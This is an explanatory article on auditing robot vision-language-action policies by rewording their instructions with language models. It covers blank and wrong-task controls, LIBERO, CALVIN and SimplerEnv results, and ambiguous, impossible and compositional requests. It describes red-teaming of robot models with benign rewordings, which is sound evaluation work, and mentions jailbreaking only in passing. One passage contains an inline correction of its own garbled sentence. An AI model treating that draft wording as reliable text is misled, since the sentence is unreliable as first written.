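# Testing robot policies with instructions rewritten by language models

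## What an instruction audit tests

Some robots are controlled by a program that turns typed instructions and pictures from the robot's cameras into movements of an arm and a gripper. Rewording an instruction can make such a program fail, even when the task stays the same. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, describe a program that could open a drawer when the instruction was "Open the drawer" but never succeeded when it was "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself".

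A person in the robot's place would understand the second sentence, though it takes a little more thought. The sentence doesn't name the drawer, and the simulated desk also has a sliding door with a handle, so the listener has to notice that only the drawer can move towards the robot. Karnik and colleagues argue that users can't just avoid such wordings, because they can't know in advance which ones will work.

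An *instruction audit* measures this weakness. The auditor keeps the task and scene fixed, rewords the instruction, and counts how often the robot still does the task. Language models write the new wordings because having people write hundreds of them is slow and expensive.

### How a policy uses an instruction

The program under test is a *policy*, a function a = π(o, c) that maps an observation o and an instruction c to the robot's next action a. The observation usually holds one or more camera images and often the robot's joint readings. The policy runs in a loop. It outputs a short stretch of movement, the scene changes, and the policy receives a new o, while c normally stays the same. A *rollout* is one attempt at one instruction from one starting state.

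Many current policies of this kind are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from internet images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, each paired with an instruction. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) distinguishes VLAs that produce movements token by token, as a language model produces words, from those that compute continuous values. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with about 7 billion parameters, is the first type. It is built on the language model LLaMA2-7B, which its developers fine-tuned to predict tokens that represent gripper movements. Karnik and colleagues also tested 3D-Diffuser, an instruction-conditioned policy that is not a VLA. It has around 200 million parameters, uses a ready-made text encoder to encode the instruction, and learned to move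 from the demonstrations in the test benchmarks.

The original LLaMA model could presumably explain what "pull it towards yourself" means, so why would a robot built on such a model fail on a sentence like that?

### Forgetting language, or never needing it

One explanation is forgetting. Training on robot data changes the same weights that carried the language ability, and little in that data rewards keeping it. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) measured this forgetting with POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored 88.87% before training on robot trajectories and 0.04% afterwards. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and the score may not reflect how much it still understood.

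(Correction to the sentence above, which came out garbled: it should end "so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers at all, and the score is a poor guide to how much it still understood.")

Researchers disagree about how to prevent this loss. In the same experiment, mixing ordinary picture questions into the robot data in equal parts did not prevent it. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) treats such mixing as effective and objects mainly to the resources it takes. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, blame the mismatch between internet data and robot data. They describe the robot's movements in ordinary language, so that training needs only small changes to the weights. If they are right, forgetting comes from the way VLAs are usually trained, and different training could avoid it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant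 to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studies policies that learn tasks one after another. Such a policy could keep its old tasks while losing the language it started with, so the result does not necessarily contradict the evidence of forgetting.

The other explanation is that training does little to make the policy use the instruction. Each demonstration has a picture and a movement for every frame, but only one sentence in total. *Seeing to Act* argues that this imbalance pushes a model towards predicting movements from the picture and ignoring the words. If a task has only one wording, the sentence only has to work as a label. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *LIBERO*, where policies did no better with encodings of full task descriptions than with encodings of task ID numbers. Those policies were small and contained no vision-language model, so the result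 is only a reason to suspect the same of VLAs.

These explanations predict different behaviour when the wording of an instruction changes. A policy that has tied its movements to particular phrases makes mistakes, while one that ignores the words performs as well as before.

The training data leave plenty of room for both. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, give the number of wordings in three widely used collections:

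- LIBERO has one instruction per task, which all the demonstrations of that task share.
- DROID has at most three instructions per demonstration.
- Bridge has one instruction per demonstration.

LIBERO has the least varied instructions. It has 130 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, or 6,500 demonstrations in total. These use fewer than 130 distinct instructions, because a few, such as "turn on the stove", recur in several scenes. In Bridge and DROID, two demonstrations of much the same task can have differently worded instructions.

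Newer models still have this problem. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran recent policies on LIBERO-Para, a set of paraphrased LIBERO instructions, without training them on it. Their success rates ranged from 51.16% to 82.24%, a far wider spread than on the original wordings.

### Four test beds

An audit needs a setting where a robot can fail without serious consequences and a program can detect the failure. The audits by Karnik and colleagues and by Srikanth and colleagues rely mainly on four simulated test beds. Each task in these test beds has a range of starting states and a *success check*, code that inspects the scene and returns yes or no. LIBERO represents a task as the pair (μ₀, g), where μ₀ is the distribution of starting states and g is the check. The instruction's wording is not part of the pair, so an auditor can change it without changing the task.

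LIBERO's task files keep the instruction separate from the starting scene and the goal. The file for "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it" has one line for the instruction, a block that sets where the cabinet, bowl and plate start, and a goal with two conditions: the top drawer is open, and the bowl is in it. An auditor replaces only the instruction line. Liu and colleagues made the instructions by taking sentence templates from descriptions of everyday activities on video and filling them with objects from the simulator. The ten tasks in the LIBERO-Goal suite share the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in what the robot has to do.

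The drawer in the opening example comes from *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021), which puts a simulated arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a switch and three coloured blocks, and defines 34 tasks there. Each single-task rollout starts from the first state of an unseen demonstration, which guarantees that the task is possible. The success check compares the scene before and after. A drawer must have moved at least 10 cm, and a block lifted from the table must have risen at least 5 cm. The check doesn't measure how the arm moved, so a robot that yanks the drawer open passes even if the instruction was to "grip the handle gently". CALVIN also has more than 400 instructions from crowd workers, and its test wordings don't appear in the training set, so the benchmark has included some variation in language from the start.

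*RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) divides each of its 100 hand-built tasks into variations and episodes. A variation usually changes the target object or its colour, and an episode changes the objects' positions. The code for each variation returns a list of descriptions, which may hold only one, as with "take lid off the saucepan". That task counts as done when a sensor detects the lid in the right place and the gripper is holding it.

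*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimplerEnv, a set of simulated copies of real robot set-ups for testing policies trained on data from real robots. In one task, the robot has to grasp and lift a Coke can placed in one of three orientations at one of 25 positions on a table. Across six policies, success rates in simulation and reality had an average correlation of 0.924 on the Google Robot tasks. Li and colleagues also varied the lighting, background, table texture, camera position and surrounding clutter, and found that the simulator reproduced the effects well. They did not vary the wording of the instructions. If rewording lowers a policy's success rate in SimplerEnv, that is decent evidence of trouble on the real robot, but the correlation does not show that the drop would be the same size there.

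### What counts as a failure

For one task, the success rate of an instruction c is the share of rollouts that pass the check:

S(c) = (1/n) · Σ g(ζᵢ)

Here ζ₁ to ζₙ are n rollouts with instruction c, from starting states in μ₀, and g is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The auditor compares S for the *canonical instruction*, the wording the benchmark supplies, with S for the rewritten instructions.

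The comparison is fair only if the new instruction is *valid*, meaning that a competent listener would take it to ask for the task that the check scores, and that the robot can do that task in the scene. The check does not detect invalid instructions. For example, Karnik and colleagues list "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" as a low-scoring instruction, with a success rate of 7.29%. Their language model wrote it for the CALVIN task of pushing a block into the drawer. A robot that opened the drawer and stopped would have followed the instruction exactly but still counted as a failure.

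Because the scene stays fixed, the audit mostly doesn't test visual robustness. That is a limitation as well as a strength, because robustness to visual changes and robustness to rewording don't reliably go together. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* uses LIBERO-Plus to measure visual robustness, and the policy OpenPI had the best average there but came fourth on the paraphrases.

Auditors often call this work *red teaming*, a term that also covers attempts to make a system do harm. Srikanth and colleagues note that the harmful kind is called jailbreaking. A jailbreaking attacker wants the robot to carry out a dangerous request, so the robot fails if it complies. An instruction audit instead uses harmless requests and looks for ones the robot doesn't carry out. A single rollout can matter to both kinds of test. For example, Karnik and colleagues show 3D-Diffuser knocking objects off the table after an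 instruction to rotate one of them slightly and keep it in place. Checking only whether the robot completed the task can miss this, so an instruction audit can't replace a safety test.

### Where the method came from

The idea of having one model write tests for another comes from work on chatbots. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to detect offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. They did this because having people write test cases by hand is expensive. Abhangi (2024) made the same argument for robots in an MIT thesis, *Red Teaming Language Conditioned Robotic Behavior*, and reported a large drop in performance on instructions written by language models.

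Abhangi was also a lead author on Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), which followed in November 2024. NeurIPS lists it under an earlier title, *Red Teaming Language-Conditioned Robot Models via Vision Language Models*. ERT gives the model that writes the instructions a picture of the scene, so that it can refer to what is actually on the table. Each test also takes longer with a robot than with a chatbot. A classifier can score a chatbot's reply in a moment, but every robot instruction needs at least one full rollout, and usually many.

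### The steps of an audit

1. Check that the policy responds to the instruction at all. Otherwise a drop of zero may only mean that it ignores the words.
2. Choose the kinds of request to test, such as paraphrases, requests that leave something for the scene to settle, commands with several parts, and phrasings unlike those in the training data.
3. Generate the instructions with a language model, search for failures of different sorts, and throw out the invalid instructions.
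4. Run the canonical and the rewritten instructions from the same starting states, and calculate the drop.
5. Find out which words cause the failures.
6. Judge whether real users would say such things.
7. Repair the policy, usually by training it on more varied wordings, and test it again on instructions it has not seen.

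## Checking first that the policy uses the instruction at all

When rewording barely changes a robot's success rate, the policy may interpret all the wordings correctly, or it may ignore the words and infer the task from the camera image. An auditor can't tell which from the drop in success rate alone.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on LIBERO under seven kinds of change, such as moving the camera, altering the lighting and rewording the instruction. A language model reworded instructions such as "push the plate to the front of the stove" by adding irrelevant context ("before turning on the burner"), restating the request as an outcome ("make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove"), or replacing the names of objects with descriptions ("the flat surface used for holding food" for the plate). Rewording lowered success rates by an average of 25.3 percentage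 points, compared with about 62 for moving the camera and about 60 for changing the arm's starting pose. Only changing the background textures had a smaller effect. Fei and colleagues therefore called the models largely insensitive to language.

Some of the ten are much less sensitive than others. OpenVLA was clearly sensitive, falling from 76.5% to 26.8%. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that predicts a sequence of actions at once, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%.

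In a small test on a real robot that had to pick up cookies, Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern but interpreted it the opposite way. Rewording the instruction lowered the success rate from 66.7% to 46.7%, the smallest drop among the six changes they tried, and they credited varied training data with making the policy robust. They may be right, but the test included no blank or wrong instruction, so it can't show whether the policy was using the words.

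### Removing or swapping the words

Fei and colleagues checked whether the simulated policies used the instruction by replacing it with an empty value and rerunning the LIBERO suites. In LIBERO-Object, where each task is to put one named grocery item in a basket, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as with the correct one. Blacking out all the cameras, by contrast, reduced success to nearly zero across the models they tested.

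Fei and colleagues also tested instructions that asked for a different object. In one scene where the robot's usual task was to pick up the alphabet soup, they kept the scene the same, changed the instruction to ask for the butter, and changed the success check to match. Across such swaps, the success rate fell almost to zero. In nearly all the recordings, the robot carried out the old task and went for the soup. The success rate alone could not show whether the robot was doing this or was confused by the new instruction.

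"Butter" wasn't a new word either, because picking up the butter is another task in the same suite. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce in that task's scene, the robot picked up the butter.

This is strong evidence that the tested policies ignore the instruction in LIBERO-Object. Fei and colleagues went further and concluded that almost all the models ignore language, but their project page limits the blank-instruction result to "some models", and the abstract they published at the CVPR conference in June 2026 leaves out the sentence about ignoring language. The narrower claim is safer, because whether a policy can succeed without using the instruction depends on the scene.

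### When the scene gives the task away

In LIBERO-Spatial, every task is to put a black bowl on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by its position, for example next to the cookie box. But each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a policy can learn which movement goes with each arrangement without using the instruction. This shortcut fails in LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one arrangement and the policy needs the instruction to tell whether to open a drawer or turn on the stove.

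The difference is easy to quantify. Suppose k tasks share one starting scene and a policy ignores the words. It then behaves the same way whichever task the auditor asks for. Let pᵢ be its chance of completing task i. If one rollout can complete only one of the tasks, these chances add up to at most 1, so the average success rate is limited:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k ≤ 1/k

A policy that ignores the instruction can score at most 10% on LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene. In LIBERO-Spatial, each task has its own scene, so the policy can choose its behavior from the scene alone, and ignoring the instruction doesn't limit its score.

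It follows that OpenVLA-OFT does use the instruction in LIBERO-Goal. Its 97.1% on canonical instructions is an average over four suites, and with only 10% on one of them the average could not exceed 77.5%. OpenVLA-OFT has a separately trained copy for each suite, so the LIBERO-Object copy may well ignore the words while the LIBERO-Goal copy depends on them. (Fei and colleagues write that the blank instruction did significant damage only in LIBERO-Long, the suite of longer tasks. That is hard to square with LIBERO-Goal, where a policy with no instruction can't know which of ten tasks to do.)

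The scores on reworded instructions also differ by suite. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the ten policies. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with additional reinforcement learning, and OpenVLA-OFT_m is one network trained on all four suites together.

| Policy | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99.0 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 53.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 98.5 | 92.7 | 88.3 | 47.6 |
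| RIPT-VLA | 80.8 | 99.7 | 88.3 | 45.4 |
| UniVLA | 86.9 | 83.9 | 64.2 | 45.6 |
| π0 | 70.0 | 58.8 | 68.4 | 39.3 |
| π0-FAST | 71.5 | 84.2 | 43.6 | 47.3 |

Seven of the ten policies score lowest on LIBERO-Goal. π0-FAST and WorldVLA do worst on LIBERO-Long, and OpenVLA scores between 21% and 28% on every suite. The LIBERO-Goal tasks don't seem to be harder in general, at least for OpenVLA-OFT, which scores 93.9% on them under changed lighting and 92.5% with new backgrounds. The gap remained after Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on more than 20,000 varied trajectories, some with rewritten instructions. That policy scored 55.1% on reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions and at least 94.8% in each of the other suites.

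An average over the suites therefore mixes scores that depend on the instruction with scores that don't. OpenVLA-OFT's 99.0% in LIBERO-Object is hardly evidence about language, because the policy does about as well there with no instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, where the policy needs the instruction, it scores only 53.2% with unfamiliar wording.

In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues attribute both problems to "modality collapse", in which the policy's learned responses to images overwhelm the much sparser signal from language. That would explain why the same training method produces a policy that ignores instructions where it can and otherwise depends on their exact wording.

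### Reacting to words without following them

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller set of language controls on 28 simulated tasks, 16 for a one-armed robot and 12 for a two-armed one. They gave each of two policies a paraphrase, no instruction, an instruction from a different task, or random English words, with 200 rollouts for each task and condition. One policy, ACT, is a small model that learned only from the benchmark's demonstrations and receives the instruction through a ready-made text encoder. The other, π0.5, is a VLA pretrained extensively on robot and internet data.

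ACT's success rate hardly changed under any of the four conditions. Paraphrasing changed it by −0.28% on the one-armed tasks and −0.57% on the two-armed ones. Morgan and colleagues hypothesize that ACT ignores the instruction, and little else would explain why it does as well on random words as on the right sentence. With canonical instructions, ACT still succeeded more often than π0.5 on the two-armed tasks, in 44.5% of rollouts compared with 12.6%, so the picture must often be enough to identify the task.

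π0.5 behaved quite differently. On the two-armed tasks its success rate fell by 63.6% with a paraphrase, 72.2% with no instruction, 87.8% with an instruction from another task, and 91.2% with random words. These are relative changes, so a fall of 63.6% means that the policy lost nearly two thirds of the success it had. Morgan and colleagues explain the order by distance from the training text, with paraphrases the closest and random words the furthest away.

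π0.5 does use the instruction, since the wrong instruction hurt its performance more than having no instruction. But a paraphrase hurt performance almost as much as deleting the instruction, which suggests that much of the policy's use of language depends on the exact wording. The drop with random words is another reason for caution, because random words don't describe a task and so can't have steered the robot to a different one. Some of that drop must come from unfamiliar text disrupting the robot's movements.

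Morgan and colleagues also give a fall of 24.0% for π0.5 on two-armed paraphrases. This most likely differs from the 63.6% because the two figures use different units and different tasks. The 63.6% is a relative change over all the two-armed tasks. Based on how the accompanying chart's caption defines its averages, the 24.0 is probably in percentage points and covers only tasks that π0.5 completed at least 10% of the time under canonical instructions.

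The base rates support this reading. A policy that averages 12.6% success can't lose an average of 24 points, so the 24-point drop can't cover all 12 tasks. The tasks it does cover must average at least 24% success, and the 12 success rates add up to only about 151 points (12 × 12.6), so there can be no more than six such tasks. If π0.5 lost the same 63.6% of its success on them, they started at about 38% (24.0 / 0.636), and there would be about four. Anyone who quotes either number should give its unit and the tasks it covers.

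By contrast, another report suggests that π0.5 can succeed without an instruction. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for instructions that make π0 and OpenVLA fail. According to Failure First, a website whose summary has the same title as the paper, the researchers left out π0.5 because it was "vision-dominant" and succeeded even with "no action" prompts. The paper's abstract doesn't mention π0.5, so this explanation is second-hand and may be wrong. If it is right, π0.5 depends on the instruction in some sets of tasks but not others. Either way, an auditor should test the particular trained policy in the particular scenes rather than rely on findings for a model of the same name.

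### Running the controls

The check takes four instructions per task:

- The canonical instruction.
- A blank one, which is an empty string with the rest of the policy's input unchanged.
- A wrong-task instruction, which is the canonical instruction for another task that the robot can do in the same scene.
- Random English words, about as many as in the canonical instruction.

The auditor saves a set of starting states and runs all four instructions from each one, so that a lucky placement of the objects can't favour one instruction. If the policy's actions are partly random, the auditor also fixes the random seed or runs each combination several times.

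Wrong-task rollouts need two success checks, one for the original task and one for the task in the new instruction. If the original task is to fetch the soup and the new instruction is to fetch the butter, the auditor needs the first check to distinguish a robot that still fetches the soup from one that fails at both tasks. The second check keeps a robot that correctly fetches the butter from being counted as a failure. Morgan and colleagues report only that success fell in their wrong-task condition, so their results don't show whether π0.5 tried to follow the new instruction.

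The wrong task should also be one that the policy does reliably from that scene when asked. LIBERO-Goal is convenient for this because its tasks share one arrangement of objects. In LIBERO-Object, the auditor can ask for another item already in the scene, but the policy may never have been trained to reach for it there. Failure to fetch the butter is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the auditor should check whether the robot fetches the soup instead.

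The blank instruction is the easiest control to misread. Robot training data rarely contain empty instructions, so a policy may fail on one because the input is unfamiliar. The wrong-task instruction avoids this problem, since its text is familiar and only the pairing with the scene is new.

The table shows how to read the common patterns. "High" means close to the canonical score.

| Blank | Wrong task: original check | Wrong task: named check | Random words | Likely explanation | What a paraphrase drop means |
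|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near zero | High | The policy ignores the words in these scenes | Nothing about language, however small it is |
| Low | Low | High | Low | The policy uses the words to choose the task | It measures robustness to rewording |
| High | Low | High | High | The policy follows familiar words and otherwise does the scene's usual task | It understates the problem, since the usual task counts as a success |
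| Low | Low | Low | Low | Unexpected text disrupts the policy, with no sign that it follows the meaning | It is real, but may come from disruption |

If the canonical score is low, none of these rows applies, because the success rate has too little room to fall. The two-armed π0.5 policy, which averages 12.6%, is close to this case.

A policy that falls back on the usual task calls for a correction. Suppose it makes use of a paraphrase in a share u of rollouts and then does as well as with the canonical instruction. In the remaining rollouts, suppose it does as well as with a blank. Then

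S(paraphrase) = u · S(canonical) + (1 − u) · S(blank)

and so

u = (S(paraphrase) − S(blank)) / (S(canonical) − S(blank))

This model is rough, because a paraphrase can also do worse than a blank instruction by sending the robot to the wrong object. But it shows that an auditor should use the blank score as the baseline. When the blank score is close to the canonical score, the denominator is close to zero and u is not informative.

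The controls require far fewer rollouts than the audit itself. For ten tasks with 50 starting states each, the three additional instructions require 1,500 extra rollouts, while a hundred paraphrases per task would require 50,000. The controls are also feasible on hardware. Morgan and colleagues included a blank-instruction condition in their trials with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts at each of five tasks.

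### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Policies A and B have both learned to put either a can of soup or a pack of butter in a basket, starting from the same arrangement of the three objects. The auditor runs each instruction from the same 50 starting states. For the paraphrase row, the auditor uses a different paraphrase for each state.

| Instruction | Success check | Policy A | Policy B |
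|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the soup in the basket" | Soup | 94% | 92% |
| Paraphrases of it | Soup | 90% | 72% |
| Blank | Soup | 92% | 12% |
| "Put the butter in the basket" | Soup | 90% | 4% |
| "Put the butter in the basket" | Butter | 2% | 86% |
| Random words | Soup | 92% | 10% |

The controls show that policy A follows instructions worse than policy B, even though its score drops by only 4 points on the paraphrases and policy B's drops by 20. Policy A puts the soup in the basket whatever the instruction is, even when the user asks for butter. Its soup scores differ by only one or two rollouts out of 50, which is well within chance.

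Policy B fetches whichever item the instruction names, so its 20-point drop reflects the change in wording. The correction gives u = (72 − 12) / (92 − 12) = 0.75, so under this rough model policy B used the paraphrase in about three quarters of the rollouts. For policy A the same formula gives (90 − 92) / (94 − 92) = −1, which is meaningless as a share.

The auditor can go on to test policy B with more demanding wordings. For policy A, the finding to report is the 2% in the butter row, which more paraphrases about soup would never have revealed.

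## Choosing which kinds of request to test

Once the controls show that a policy uses its instructions, the auditor must choose which kinds of new instruction to give it. Most audits draw on four kinds: paraphrases, underspecified requests, compositional commands and out-of-distribution phrasings. The right response depends on the kind, and a benchmark's success check can't score all four.

An invented kitchen scene is enough to compare the kinds of request. A counter holds a bowl, a plate, a red mug and a blue mug. A stove and a cabinet with one drawer are next to the counter. The robot has learned four tasks: "put the bowl on the stove", "put the red mug on the plate", "turn on the stove" and "open the drawer".

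### Paraphrases

A *paraphrase* asks for the same task in the same scene using different words. For "put the bowl on the stove", an auditor might try "place the bowl on the burner" or "could you set that bowl down on the stove?" The robot should do the same thing it does for the canonical instruction, so the benchmark's check works unchanged.

A paraphrase can change too little. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes rerunning a LIBERO-Spatial test because the first set of paraphrases only put extra words in front of the original sentence. A policy that recognises the old sentence inside the new one can pass such a test, and the second set was handwritten. A paraphrase can also change too much. "Move the round dish to the stove" sounds harmless, but the plate is a round dish too. (LIBERO-Para, the paraphrase set mentioned earlier, sorts its rewordings into 43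 types, which helps in tracing a failure to particular words.)

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces INT-ACT, a suite of 50 simulated tasks that extends SimplerEnv. Three groups of tasks reword the instruction without changing its meaning. One uses verbs that are rarer in the Bridge training data, one describes an object by its appearance ("a purple object" for an eggplant), and one adds a negated mention of an irrelevant object.

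INT-ACT scores *intention* separately from success. A rollout counts as correct in intention if the gripper comes within 5 cm of the right object at any moment, even if the robot then fails to pick it up. The table gives both scores as percentages, before and after the change. π0 here is the released model after fine-tuning on Bridge, and SpatialVLA is a VLA that produces movements token by token.

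| Policy | Change | Intention | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Rarer verb | 99.0 → 88.9 | 47.6 → 38.5 |
| π0 | Appearance | 99.0 → 95.5 | 59.8 → 43.1 |
| π0 | Negation | 95.9 → 71.9 | 46.5 → 22.2 |
| SpatialVLA | Rarer verb | 100 → 52.1 | 39.6 → 29.2 |
| SpatialVLA | Appearance | 100 → 70.8 | 43.8 → 39.6 |
| SpatialVLA | Negation | 100 → 71.9 | 22.9 → 22.9 |

When instructions described appearance, SpatialVLA's success rate fell by only about 4 points, but it stopped reaching the right object in almost three out of ten rollouts. Most of those rollouts came from tasks that it usually failed anyway, such as putting a carrot on a plate, so the success rate had little room to fall.

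π0 shows the opposite pattern. When the instruction described a spoon by its appearance, the robot still reached the spoon in 92% of rollouts, but its success rate at putting the spoon on a towel fell from 46% to 6%. Most of the failures were failed grasps. The spoon was the same spoon in the same place, so the new words must have disturbed a movement that had nothing to do with them. Fang and colleagues call this an "Intention-Action Gap" and conclude that VLAs keep a general sense of what to do but can't reliably carry it out.

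That conclusion overstates how well the policies understand language. The original SimplerEnv scenes contain only the object to move and its destination, so a policy that ignored the instruction would still usually head for the right object. One INT-ACT task removes this advantage by placing an orange near a carton of orange juice. When π0 was told to put the orange juice on the plate, its intention score fell from 87.5% to 1.4%, and the robot moved a wrong object in 78% of rollouts.

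The same carton distorts the negation result, which is an average over four tasks. The orange juice task alone accounts for about 21 of the 24 points that π0 lost in intention. The robot moved a wrong object in 78% of that task's rollouts too, so the orange was almost certainly in the scene. Most of the drop in intention seems to come from the orange rather than the word "not". An intention score is still worth recording, but only in scenes with more than one object that the robot might plausibly reach for.

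### Underspecified requests

An *underspecified request* leaves out something the listener needs to identify the task. Sometimes the scene supplies the missing detail, as in Karnik and colleagues' example of "Pick up the stuff on the table" when the table holds only a can. In the kitchen, "turn it on" can only mean the stove, and "open it" the drawer. In these cases, the robot should simply do the task, and the usual check can score it.

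"Put the mug on the plate" is different, because there are two mugs. Suppose the success check requires the red one. A robot that picks a mug at random passes half the time, while a robot that asks which mug the user wants fails every time. The success rate then favours guessing. (Small words matter here. "Put *a* mug on the plate" leaves the choice to the robot, so the check should accept either mug.)

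Zhan and colleagues ran an extreme version of this test, replacing every LIBERO instruction with one generic command such as "do something". π0.5 still passed the original success checks in 46.9% of rollouts on average:

- 72.8% in LIBERO-Long
- 56.2% in LIBERO-Object
- 47.8% in LIBERO-Spatial
- 10.8% in LIBERO-Goal

The last figure is close to the 10% limit worked out earlier for LIBERO-Goal, while in the other suites a policy can infer the task from the scene. If a person told to "do something" put the soup in the basket, that wouldn't show they had understood a request to put it there.

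Several research groups have built robots that do more than guess when a request is ambiguous. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) describes a VLA with two modes. It first uses the request and a picture to determine whether the request is ambiguous. If it is, the robot asks questions until it has a clear instruction, and only then starts to move. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) addresses which question to ask. The question that in theory best narrows down the candidates may be hard for a person to answer, and a wrong answer leads to another round of questions. Asking isn't always the best response. In *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a robot responds to "I'm thirsty" by exploring the room for cups and drinks.

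Models that plan for robots rarely ask clarifying questions unless their prompt tells them to. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models on 6,069 pairs, each a picture and an instruction that a robot should not carry out as given. These models write plans in text, so unlike an ordinary VLA they can ask a question. They held back on 41.3% of requests for an object that wasn't there, but on only 2.6% of requests that fitted several objects. In a closer look at one model, GPT-5.4, the most common failure was picking one of the possible targets without asking.

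On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for planning robot tasks, held back 18.2% of the time, and 90.8% of the time when the prompt explicitly allowed it. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for holding back, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the prompted model would still act on a clear request or would ask unnecessary questions, such as "which bowl?" when there is only one.

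### Requests that nobody could carry out

People sometimes make requests in good faith that a robot can't carry out in the scene. For example, a user might say "Put the teapot on the stove", having forgotten that the teapot is in another room. *VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate by instructions, cites a 2002 study in which people misremembered where an object was about once in seven tries.

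Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight VLAs on such requests in *ConflictVLA-Bench*. They started from LIBERO tasks and wrote instructions that contradicted themselves, named a missing object, described a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible. For each one, they also ran the original valid instruction from the same starting state.

π0.5 completed the original task in 94.5% of rollouts with valid instructions and in 77.2% with the broken ones. For instructions that contradicted themselves the figures were 95.0% and 93.8%, so the contradiction made almost no difference. OpenVLA looks more cautious at first, since it fell from 78.7% to 22.5%. To find out whether it was holding back, Hou and colleagues took the pairs in which the policy succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the broken one. They then measured how far the gripper closed in on the original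 object, as a fraction of how far it did so in the valid rollout. For OpenVLA the average was 68.7%. In many of its failures the robot had gone for the original object and bungled the job, a pattern that Hou and colleagues call *Failed Persistence*.

Some of the high completion rates may come from policies that can complete the tasks in these scenes without using the instructions. The controls described earlier would detect this.

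Hou and colleagues also tried adding a prompt that told the policy to check the request before acting. With this prompt, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 points less often on broken instructions, but its success on valid ones fell by 38.8 points. The prompt seems to have confused the policy more than it made it careful. Hou and colleagues could see this because they paired broken instructions with valid ones, and an audit of ambiguous requests needs the same pairing. For both the clear and the unclear version of a request, the auditor should record how often the robot asks for clarification or, if it can't ask, how often it stays still.

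### Compositional commands

A *compositional command* combines several steps, objects, attributes or relations, each of which may be familiar alone. An instruction's length doesn't reliably show whether it is compositional. "Put the red mug on the stove" is compositional for a robot that has moved the red mug and has put other things on the stove, but has never put that mug there. The longer instruction "Reach for the bowl, grip it by the rim, lift it and set it on the stove" paraphrases a single task the robot has already learned, so the existing check can score everything except whether the robot grips the rim.

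A new combination needs a new success check, and the auditor has to confirm that the task is physically possible. For a sequence such as "put the bowl on the stove, then open the drawer", a LIBERO-style check would test only whether the bowl is on the stove and the drawer is open at the end, so a robot that opened the drawer first would pass. If the order matters, the auditor also has to log when each condition first becomes true.

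There is also no canonical score to compare with, so the auditor has to calculate a baseline from the success rates of the separate steps. Suppose the robot succeeds at moving the bowl in 90% of rollouts and at opening the drawer in 80%. If the steps don't affect each other, it should complete the sequence in about 72% (0.9 × 0.8). If it completes only 45%, the 27-point gap may have nothing to do with language, because moving the bowl leaves the arm in a position from which no drawer demonstration started. The auditor can check by saving the states that follow a successful first step and giving the plain instruction "open the drawer" from there. If that works half the time, the expected rate for the sequence is 45% (0.9 × 0.5), and the combined wording did no extra harm.

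Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, tested new combinations without changing the starting scene at all. They took LIBERO scenes and wrote 59 further tasks that were possible with the objects already there, confirming each in the simulator. The tasks vary four things, which Hou and Zhao call semantic dimensions. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones, with 20 rollouts per task:

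| What changes | Example | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object to move | Bowl becomes ramekin | 38 | 29.3% |
| The destination | Plate becomes stove | 13 | 0% |
| The description that picks out one of several similar objects | Right of the ramekin becomes right of the plate | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action | Putting a bowl somewhere becomes opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5 can evidently tell destinations apart where its training required it to. Some of the original tasks in LIBERO-Goal differ only in where the bowl goes, and π0.5 succeeds in 97.0% of rollouts there. Hou and Zhao therefore go too far when they conclude from the 260 failures in the second row that π0.5 almost completely ignores words for destinations. Twelve of the 13 tasks in that row come from LIBERO-Spatial, where every demonstration ends with the bowl on the plate. π0.5 failed to apply its ability to distinguish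 destinations in those scenes, which is still a serious failure of composition.

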